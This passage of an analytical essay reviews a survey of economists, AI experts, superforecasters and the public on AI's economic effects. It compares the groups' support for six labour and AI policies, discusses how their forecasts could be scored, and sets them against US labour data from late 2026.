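The cost condition matters because an AI that costs as much as the worker it replaces saves nothing in Acemoglu's formula, however capable it is. It could still add to the workforce, but only as fast as people could afford to build and run more of it.

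A respondent could therefore accept the whole scenario and still reasonably expect 3.3% growth to 2030. Growth that modest is harder to defend for the late 2040s, because firms would have had time to build robots and cut costs with the help of AI researchers. Growth of 3.5% in that period would require lasting bottlenecks, strict political limits or adoption nearly as slow as electricity's.

Any of these is possible, and economists mentioned all of them. But none of the nine printed explanations of GDP growth includes an estimate of how much essential work people would still be doing in the 2040s, the number that matters most in the models.

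## Which policies each group supports

Retraining for displaced workers was the most popular of the survey's six policies in every group. Economists and the public disagreed most about a federal job guarantee, which 57% of the public and 14% of economists supported. Economists' support for a policy was only weakly related to how much they expected it to raise growth or labour force participation. None of the six appears to have become law by early December 2026.

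### The six proposals

Four of the policies would help workers, one would speed up AI and one would tax it. Three would be funded by a value-added tax (VAT), a kind of sales tax that the United States doesn't have.

| Policy | What it does | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | Pays up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years, and up to $5,000 for relocation, to unemployed people from industries at high risk of automation | 0.5% payroll tax, split between employers and employees |
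| Unemployment insurance | Pays people who lose jobs in those industries 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months, or half of any pay cut in a new job for up to two years | Employers' payroll tax on the first $7,000 of pay rises from 6% to 15% |
| Universal basic income | Pays every adult citizen $1,000 a month | 15% VAT |
| "Manhattan Project for AI" | Spends about $120 billion a year on AI development, creates a federal AI agency and speeds up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply | 0.7% VAT |
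| Compute tax | Charges $50 per megawatt-hour on an organisation's AI electricity use above 100,000 megawatt-hours a year | Raises money, which goes to consumers as cheques |
| Job guarantee | Offers any adult a job with benefits at $15 an hour or more | 0.5% VAT |

The tax increase for unemployment insurance has a rate 18 times that of the retraining tax, but it would cost a worker who earns $60,000 only about twice as much ($630 a year, compared with $300), because it applies to a small part of the worker's pay. Economists described the retraining tax as tiny and repeatedly criticised the unemployment insurance increase.

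The job guarantee looks underfunded. If a 0.7% VAT raises $120 billion, a 0.5% VAT raises about $86 billion, enough to pay roughly 2.7 million full-time workers $15 an hour, with nothing left for health insurance, materials or supervision. Nearly seven million Americans were already unemployed in January 2025. The proposal commits the Treasury to paying all costs, so it would have to cover any shortfall.

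The compute tax would raise the average electricity price for the largest AI users by about 38%, but the cheques would be small. Taxing all the electricity AI used in 2024, about 40 million megawatt-hours, would raise $2 billion, or about $8 per adult. If AI's share of US electricity rose from 1% to the 7.4% that economists expect by 2030 in the rapid scenario, each adult would get around $55 a year.

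### What the survey asked about each policy

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast growth and participation if the United States adopted none of the policies by the end of 2026, and if it adopted exactly one. Respondents made these forecasts for the rapid scenario and with no scenario specified. The team told them to ignore the political conditions that might lead to a policy's adoption.

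Respondents also said whether the government should adopt each policy, choosing from "Yes, with at most minor alterations", "No" and "Unsure". Someone who wants a basic income but objects to a 15% VAT could not easily answer yes, so the results measure support for a whole package.

This question didn't include a scenario either, so the survey can't show how many economists who oppose a basic income today would support one if AI did most people's jobs.

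Respondents estimated the probability that the United States would adopt each policy, or one that a panel of economists judged similar, by the end of 2026.

### Support in each group

| Share in favour | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public | *Economists against* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | *19.9%* |
| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% | *17.6%* |
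| AI programme | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% | *17.0%* |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% | *38.2%* |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% | *45.9%* |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% | *56.8%* |

According to the paper's appendix, 55.8% of economists and 34.6% of AI experts (18 of 52) support the AI programme. AI experts' support for unemployment insurance is also 55.8%, so the figures are easy to mix up.

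In the abstract, Karger and colleagues contrast experts, who favour targeted help such as retraining, with the public, who also support a job guarantee and a basic income. The contrast is clear for the job guarantee but weak for the basic income. Economists and the public differ by 43 percentage points on the job guarantee and 25 on the compute tax, but by only 10.5 on the basic income. With samples this small, a gap of less than about 12 points could plausibly be due to chance, and the economists' uneven weights raise that threshold. Public support for the basic income also falls just short of a majority.

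Economists are almost evenly split on it, with 37.4% for and 38.2% against. That is the third-highest opposition to any policy, after the job guarantee and the compute tax, though Karger and colleagues describe it as the second-highest.

### Predicted effects and economists' support

The table shows the median effects that economists predicted for 2030, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the prediction with no scenario specified, and the second is for the rapid scenario.

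| | Annual growth | Participation rate | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1.0 | 71.8% |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% |
| AI programme | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% |
| Basic income | 0 / 0 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 37.4% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1.0 / +2.0 | 13.7% |

The job guarantee is predicted to raise participation the most but has the least support. Economists predicted no effect from unemployment insurance or the compute tax, but twice as many supported the insurance as the tax.

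Their written reasons help explain this. Many expected a job guarantee to create "make-work" and draw people away from more productive employers, so that the economy would gain little even with more people in the labour force. Several supporters of unemployment insurance valued its protection of people's incomes and spending after a job loss, which a forecast of participation doesn't measure. Similarly, someone might support a basic income because it reduces poverty, even if some people choose to work less.

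Economists disagreed about the effect of unemployment insurance, though their median estimate was zero. Some thought better benefits would keep people looking for work, since they have to stay in the labour force to qualify. Others thought 18 months of benefits would discourage people from taking jobs. Karger and colleagues cite evidence for the more hopeful view from Hyman, Kovak and Leive, who studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers hurt by foreign competition. They found that this type of help shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself.

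Economists' forecast for the AI programme is more optimistic than it looks, because a policy adopted at the end of 2026 could affect only the last three of the five years that the growth forecast covers. To raise the five-year average by 0.3 points, the programme would have to add 0.5 points in each of those three years. That is as large as the gap between economists' unconditional growth forecast and their forecast for slow AI progress. The programme's annual budget is only about a quarter of the $448 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025. Some economists expected most of the benefit to come from faster permits, which could raise growth without much public spending.

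AI experts predicted an even larger boost from the programme, 0.4 to 0.5 points, but were much less likely than economists to support it. Karger and colleagues suggest the experts may worry about government-directed research crowding out better private work. Some may also not want AI to advance faster.

These predicted effects are imprecise. Economists forecast growth of 3.0% in the rapid scenario if the government adopted none of the policies, but 3.3% when the survey asked about that scenario without mentioning policy. They thought adoption was unlikely, so the two forecasts should be almost the same, but they differ by as much as the biggest effect economists predicted for any policy.

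### Why economists and the public disagree

Karger and colleagues note that the two groups' economic forecasts differ too modestly to explain the much larger gap on policy. The public expects slightly better results from the policies. It predicts that a job guarantee would raise participation by 2 points by 2030 and that a basic income would lower it by only 1. But superforecasters made very similar predictions about both policies, and only 28.9% of them support the job guarantee.

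Self-interest may explain part of the gap on basic income. A person who receives $12,000 a year and pays a 15% VAT gains money unless they spend more than $80,000 before the tax. Most Americans spend less than that, so they would gain from the policy, before counting any wider effects on the economy. Many of the economists have high incomes, and 60% of them work in Europe, where they would neither receive the payment nor pay most of the tax.

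Economists also paid close attention to how each policy would be funded, and often cited the 15% VAT as a reason to oppose the basic income. Members of the public received a small flat fee, so they had less reason to work through such details, and some may have judged a policy by its name. The team used consistency checks to filter the public's economic forecasts but not its policy answers, so the policy results cover all 401 members of the public, including any who answered hastily.

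A much larger poll suggests that support for government action doesn't depend entirely on people overlooking the drawbacks. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) measured support for 79 economic policies after respondents had read short arguments for and against each one. More people supported than opposed 61 of them, and policies on jobs and training did best. CSAIP wants the gains from AI to be widely shared, and arguments of a sentence or two are a much weaker test than a real political campaign. But policies that were popular only because people hadn't heard any objections should have done badly.

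Retraining is popular even among people who fear AI most. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters, commissioned by the campaign group Working Families Power, in which 84% supported free training for workers displaced by AI. The least popular idea in the poll, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69% support.

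Greater public trust in government is a less convincing explanation. Some economists doubted that officials could find useful work for everyone who wanted it, but the public may not have more faith in them. The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI* cites a Stanford report in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People could distrust the government on AI and still trust it to run a jobs programme, though Karger's survey didn't measure either kind of trust.

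Most superforecasters and AI experts aren't economists, but the team paid them by the hour to think carefully. Their support for the job guarantee falls between that of economists and that of the public. This suggests that economic training and time spent on the survey may both affect support, although the groups also differ in many other ways, such as income and politics.

### Adoption by the end of 2026

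Every group thought each policy was unlikely to pass in time. These are the median probabilities:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 10% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Unemployment insurance | 10% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| AI programme | 15% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Basic income | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Compute tax | 6.6% | 9.5% | 1% | 15% |
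| Job guarantee | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave every policy the lowest odds of passing, and the public gave the highest. Every group thought the AI programme was the most likely to pass, though half of the superforecasters opposed it.

Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that resemble the worker policies. The closest match to the unemployment insurance proposal is a bill that Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced in October. It would set national minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers and help people displaced by AI to retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%, up from the current maximum of 26. Economists forecast 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario, which is too low to trigger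 that extension.

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes two bills that would tax AI to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, and could spend the money on retraining. The other bill, from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues, would tax AI companies based on how much text their systems process and use the revenue to create jobs. Its tax rate would rise with unemployment. The survey's compute tax would instead tax electricity and send the money to consumers.

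Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution in Congress calling for a federal job guarantee that pays at least $25 an hour, $10 more than the survey's version, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

Most of these proposals had stalled, according to World Journal's *憂AI搶工作 民主黨參議員提擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language summary of a New York Times report from 23 October. Even a bipartisan bill that would only require companies to report AI-related layoffs had stalled, as Republicans largely followed President Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

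The closest match to the AI programme is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in science that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project but provided no new money itself, let alone $120 billion a year. A panel of economists might call the two similar, but only if it judged leniently.

### Criticism of the policy questions

*Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with help from an AI system, criticises the choice of policies and the 2026 deadline. The blogger objects that the list of responses to disruption includes a programme that would subsidise AI companies, and calls economists' preference for it over the compute tax a sign of "a captured agenda". The post also argues that the team should have collected a wider range of practical ideas.

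The answers give little support to the charge of capture. AI experts, about half of whom work in the industry, were less likely than economists to support the AI programme and more likely to support the compute tax. The programme was also worth including because a list made up only of policies to protect workers couldn't have shown how people compare such protection with faster growth.

The complaint that the policies cover a narrow range of ideas is stronger. Most would help people after they lose a job, and only the compute tax would make automation more expensive. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) has a broader framework, which sorts policies into "brakes", "steers", "buffers" and "shifts". Karger's team did invite respondents to suggest other policies and to rank the six, but the published policy results include neither.

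The blogger also dismisses the questions about adoption by the end of 2026 as "expensive noise", arguing that Congress was obviously not going to pass major welfare laws within a year. But this was less obvious to some respondents than to others. The public gave the job guarantee a 10% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 0%. The short deadline also lets the team check these forecasts years before the economic ones, and it matches the date respondents had to assume when they predicted each policy's effects.

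Still, the team could have asked about 2030 as well. Many respondents wrote that rapid AI progress would make safety-net policies more likely, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable, but the team didn't ask them to quantify this. The deadline also falls a few days before Congress changes hands in January 2027, so policies passed by the new majorities won't count. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

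## Checking the forecasts against events

Most of the survey's forecasts can't be scored before 2030. Many never will be, because they assume an AI scenario that may not happen. Five short-term questions can be scored sooner, but the paper doesn't report the groups' answers. So far, AI has advanced faster in mathematics and software than forecasters usually expected. Unemployment in November 2026 was the same as at the start of 2025, while labour force participation had already fallen half as far as economists expected it to fall by 2030.

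### What comes due and when

Karger and colleagues asked for low, middle and high estimates of five near-term figures: the unemployment and inflation rates in March 2026, the growth of GDP and of labour productivity between the last quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the revenue of the top AI company at the end of 2026. The table shows when the outcomes of these and the longer-term forecasts become known.

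| Forecast | Outcome known |
|---|---|
| Unemployment and inflation in March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Adoption of the six policies by the end of 2026 | Early 2027 |
| GDP and productivity growth to the end of 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Revenue of the top AI company | By April 2027 |
| Growth from 2025 to 2029, participation and unemployment at the start of 2030 | Early 2030 |
| The expert panel's vote on the AI scenarios | End of 2030 |
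| Everything for 2050 | 2050 |

The paper lists the short-term questions but not the forecasts people gave. Its appendix has results on AI progress, economic outcomes and policies, but no section on the short-term forecasts. The team can already score the forecasts for the two March questions, but outsiders can't do so without seeing them.

A fair score would have to account for when each person answered. People who took the survey in October 2025 were forecasting five months ahead, while those who answered at the end of February were forecasting the following month. The October respondents also had less information than usual, because a government shutdown prevented the collection of that month's unemployment data.

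Four of the five questions are about the general economy, which AI was unlikely to change much within a few months. Five outcomes are also too few to rank the groups. Everyone forecast the same five, so a single surprise, such as a jump in oil prices, could make a whole group look inaccurate.

### The revenue question

The revenue question is the only one of the five that is mainly about AI. It covers companies that earn more than half their revenue from AI models, tools or services, which excludes Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The measure is **annual recurring revenue**, or continuing sales expressed as a yearly rate. The survey page showed $10 billion for OpenAI in June 2025.

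The answer will probably be between $70 billion and $80 billion, and Anthropic will probably be the top company. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $67 billion a year, and investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion.

A second estimate is slightly higher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects revenue of $53 billion for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* gives revenue for the first nine months as $33.2 billion. That leaves nearly $20 billion for the last quarter, an annual rate of about $79 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

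These figures are at least seven times the number on the survey page. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) found that OpenAI's revenue rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. A respondent who expected the $10 billion to keep tripling every year would have forecast about $52 billion. That forecast would have seemed bold in late 2025, but it will probably turn out too low.

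The exact revenue figure may be disputed. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure well below earlier reports. Anthropic also counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The survey's definition doesn't specify which method to use. If the companies don't publish suitable figures, the survey team will use the median of estimates from at least three news outlets.

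One standard way to score low, middle and high estimates is to penalise each by its distance from the outcome, with weights that depend on the side it missed. An outcome above someone's high estimate should happen only 10% of the time, so the penalty is 0.9 times the gap. An outcome below the high estimate costs 0.1 times the gap. The weights are reversed for the low estimate, and the middle one costs half the gap either way. Here are two invented forecasters, if revenue turns out to be $75 billion:

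| | Low, middle and high estimates | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | $20, $30 and $50 billion | 5.5 + 22.5 + 22.5 | 50.5 |
| Forecaster B | $30, $60 and $120 billion | 4.5 + 7.5 + 4.5 | 16.5 |

B scores better partly because B's middle estimate is closer to the outcome and partly because B's range is wider. A's narrow range would have scored well in a year with no surprises.

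A forecaster could be badly wrong about AI revenue and still be right about GDP, because AI's effect on growth depends mostly on what customers do with it. Revenue of $75 billion is about 0.25% of a $30 trillion economy, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Respondents forecast the economy under three scenarios, but the panel can choose only one of them in 2030, so the forecasts for the other two can never be checked. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If their odds are correct, the survey's most quoted figures, such as 3.5% growth and 55% participation in that scenario, will probably never be checked.

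The growth forecasts run to the beginning of 2030, but the panel votes at the end of that year, so the growth figure will come out months before anyone knows which scenario's forecast to compare it with.

Even a forecast that matches the outcome would be weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was right. If the panel chooses the moderate scenario and growth is 2.6%, the economists' median forecast will have been exactly right. But a recession in 2028 might have lowered growth from 3.2% to 2.6%, in which case two errors would have cancelled out.

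A conditional forecast also may not measure cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win.

The same problem affects the AI scenarios. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips, for example, would slow both AI progress and the economy. A careful forecaster would expect lower growth in the slow scenario partly because such disasters are more common there, so the gap between her slow and rapid forecasts would overstate AI's effect on growth. The gap could understate AI's effect on participation, since a war or recession might also push people out of the labour force. The estimate of 10 million lost jobs relies on this kind of gap.

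Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding more conditions, such as whether there is a war. Ten yes-or-no conditions would create 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through, but Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could handle them. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study conditional forecasting, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with the US economy.

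### Scoring the scenario odds

The odds themselves are easier to score, because the vote will have a clear winner. A common measure is the **Brier score**, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, counting the winner as 1 and the others as 0. If the moderate scenario wins, the economists' average odds score:

(0.386 − 0)² + (0.474 − 1)² + (0.140 − 0)² = 0.45

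Lower is better. Someone who gave each scenario a third would score 0.67 whatever happened.

| Score of the group's average odds | Slow wins | Moderate wins | Rapid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| AI experts | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Superforecasters | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| General public | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.01 |

Economists and AI experts would score almost the same whichever scenario wins the vote, so the result can't show which group understood AI better. If the rapid scenario wins, the public will have scored best, but every group will have scored worse than someone who treated the three scenarios as equally likely. Individual forecasts vary much more than these group averages, so the vote will be more useful for comparing individual forecasters than for comparing professions.

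### AI in late 2026 compared with the scenarios

#### Research and mathematics

None of the scenarios mentions mathematics, where AI made some of its most striking progress in 2026. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical questions that each carried a $1 million prize. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In November, researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

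In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. About a year after the survey opened, that description no longer fit mathematics.

The research examples in the faster scenarios, such as fusion parts and cancer cures, mostly involve physical experiments. AI could do years of mathematics in weeks, as in the rapid scenario, and still be far from doing the same in medicine, because a computer can check a proof but a cancer treatment has to be tried on patients.

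#### Software and office work

AI had passed the slow scenario's software test by late 2026, since agents could often finish jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or more. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all freelance jobs of up to five days. This is harder because "almost all" includes jobs with vague instructions or unusual old code.

Software is well ahead of other office work in its use of AI agents. Coding agents became the AI companies' biggest source of business, and the Hindustan Times article describes their heaviest users as nearly always software engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI also released general agents for other office workers in 2026. However, the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. Accountants may use agents less because the agents are worse at accounting, or because their firms are slower to change.

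Alexander says that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters, one of the groups surveyed, on ordinary forecasting questions, and that almost nobody thought this possible a year earlier. But these systems have underestimated AI progress too.

#### Creative work and robots

The survey included a short quiz about AI's current abilities, which gives a starting point for checking forecasts in the other areas. The answer to one question came from a review of studies published up to January 2025, which found no significant difference in creativity between people's ideas and AI's. The answer to another came from an October 2024 test in which 11,000 people tried to tell AI images from human art. The median person got 60% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

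AI was therefore good at short creative tasks before the survey began. The scenarios differ mainly on longer work such as novels, which neither study tested.

Robots started further behind. According to the same quiz, the best-selling professional service robots in 2023 were for transport and logistics, work that is much simpler than doing housework in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even the moderate scenario requires robots that work in any US home and taxis that drive anywhere a person can. A robotaxi service that covers only certain cities doesn't count, because the official definition rules out built-in limits on place, weather or time of day.

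#### One vote on uneven progress

In 2030, the panel might choose the "rapid" scenario because of AI's progress in mathematics and software, even if robots fell short of the moderate scenario. The team would then compare actual growth with forecasts from people who may have assumed that robots could do plumbing repairs. A forecast that turned out too high might have been reasonable given the capabilities the forecaster had in mind.

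Some of the survey's other questions could help check the forecasts. One asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2030, a single household robot on the market could do at least four of five chores with a success rate above 99%. The chores include laundry and cooking basic meals. Another asked whether leading AI systems will generally carry out requests correctly with little oversight. Respondents also divided 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, according to how strongly progress in each alone would affect the economy.

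The team could use those answers to separate people who expected robots to drive growth from those who expected software to. The appendix's results on AI progress include only the odds for the scenarios.

### The economy so far

The table compares the official figures for November 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), with the groups' unconditional medians for the start of 2030. For each group, the last column is the participation rate multiplied by the employed share of the labour force. For economists, that is 61.0% × 0.95, or 58.0%.

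| | Participation rate | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 62.6% | 4.0% | 60.1% |
| November 2025 | 62.5% | 4.5% | 59.6% |
| November 2026 | 61.8% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| *Forecasts for 2030* | | | |
| Economists | 61.0% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 4.8% | 58.4% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 4.6% | 59.1% |
| General public | 62.0% | 4.3% | 59.3% |

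Participation has fallen by 0.8 percentage points since January 2025. Economists expected it to fall by 1.6 points over five years, so half of that decline has happened in a little over a third of the time. Participation is already below the superforecasters' and the public's forecasts. If it kept falling at the same average pace, it would reach 60.4% by 2030, between the economists' forecasts for the moderate and rapid scenarios.

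AI is probably not the main reason. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) points to President Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of baby boomers. The rate has also changed little since January 2026, so most of the year's fall came in its first two months, which doesn't fit well with AI gradually replacing workers.

Someone who forecast 61% because of AI might therefore be right for the wrong reason. The team asked for written explanations, so it can check whether the most accurate forecasters also named the right causes.

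The unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the year, although a slightly smaller share of adults had jobs. The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people, with 913,000 fewer unemployed and 123,000 fewer in work. Unemployment can be low while participation falls, a combination economists forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario. They also expected unemployment to rise to 5% by 2030, but that rise hasn't begun.

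#### Jobs and pay by industry

Two of the changes within industries go against the economists' forecasts. They expected most blue-collar occupations to shrink by 2030, but manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. The Los Angeles Times credits investment in AI with boosting blue-collar hiring. The economists also expected business and analytical work, which includes finance, to grow slightly as a share of the labour force, but financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025.

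Neither change is large. The manufacturing gain is about half a percent of the country's industrial jobs, and hiring for a building boom may stop when the boom ends. Healthcare has followed the forecasts more closely, adding about 30,000 jobs a month over the previous year, nearly half of all net job growth.

Pay has risen more slowly than prices. Hourly earnings rose 3.0% in the year to November, while Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, puts inflation at 3.7% over roughly the same period. Economists expected the typical household's income, after inflation, to be about 4% higher in 2030 than in 2023. That forecast could still be right despite one bad year for hourly pay, because household income also depends on hours, benefits and how many people in a household work.

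#### Why one year can't settle a five-year average

The growth forecasts are averages for 2025 to 2029, so an extra percentage point of growth in 2026 alone would raise the average by only 0.2 points. The economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by 1.3 points, which is equivalent to 6.5 extra points of growth spread over the five years.

The government also revises its early figures. It first reported that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut this to 3,000. The groups' median unconditional growth forecasts are all 2.4% or 2.5%, so an ordinary revision could change which group looks most accurate. Participation is a better test because the groups' medians differ more, ranging from 61.0% to 62.0%.

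### How well the groups have forecast AI before

The best record of earlier forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, answered 172 questions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

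Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
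| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong, but they too gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The four results are also correlated, because AI systems improved generally. Anyone who expected slower improvement was likely to miss all four, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

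Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred, though the superforecasters were more cautious and came closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

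Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

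### Which group to trust on what

This record favours the AI experts over the superforecasters on AI's abilities. It also suggests both groups' odds for fast progress may be too low. But the tournament ended before the current survey began, and forecasters who know they were too cautious may have corrected for it since. The jump in the odds of rapid progress between the main survey and its February 2026 repeat suggests some did. Alexander's example from the summer of 2026 suggests the correction was still too small.

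The tournament provides much less reason to prefer anyone's economic forecasts. GDP growth and labor force participation usually change slowly, so superforecasters may predict them well by following trends, even though doing so made them miss AI's progress. Those predictions would be poor if AI broke the trends, a possibility the rapid scenario is meant to explore. Economists know more about how investment, wages and retirement affect each other, but the tournament didn't test that knowledge.

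Being wrong about AI's speed might also matter less for growth than one would expect. Suppose the true odds were 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid. With the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario, expected growth to 2030 would be:

0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 = 2.9

That is only 0.4 percentage points above their unconditional forecast. Anyone who expects growth of 5% or more must believe the economists are also wrong about the economy, and the economists' record on AI benchmarks can't show that they are.

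One possible solution is to find the people with the best short-term record and trust their long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to do something similar with LEAP, its monthly panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says it wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions such as coding benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics.

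In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy could still be linked to economic forecasts, since 2030 is much closer and growth is easier to forecast than extinction. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including one on labour force participation in OECD countries, so skill at forecasting AI can then be compared directly with skill at forecasting work.
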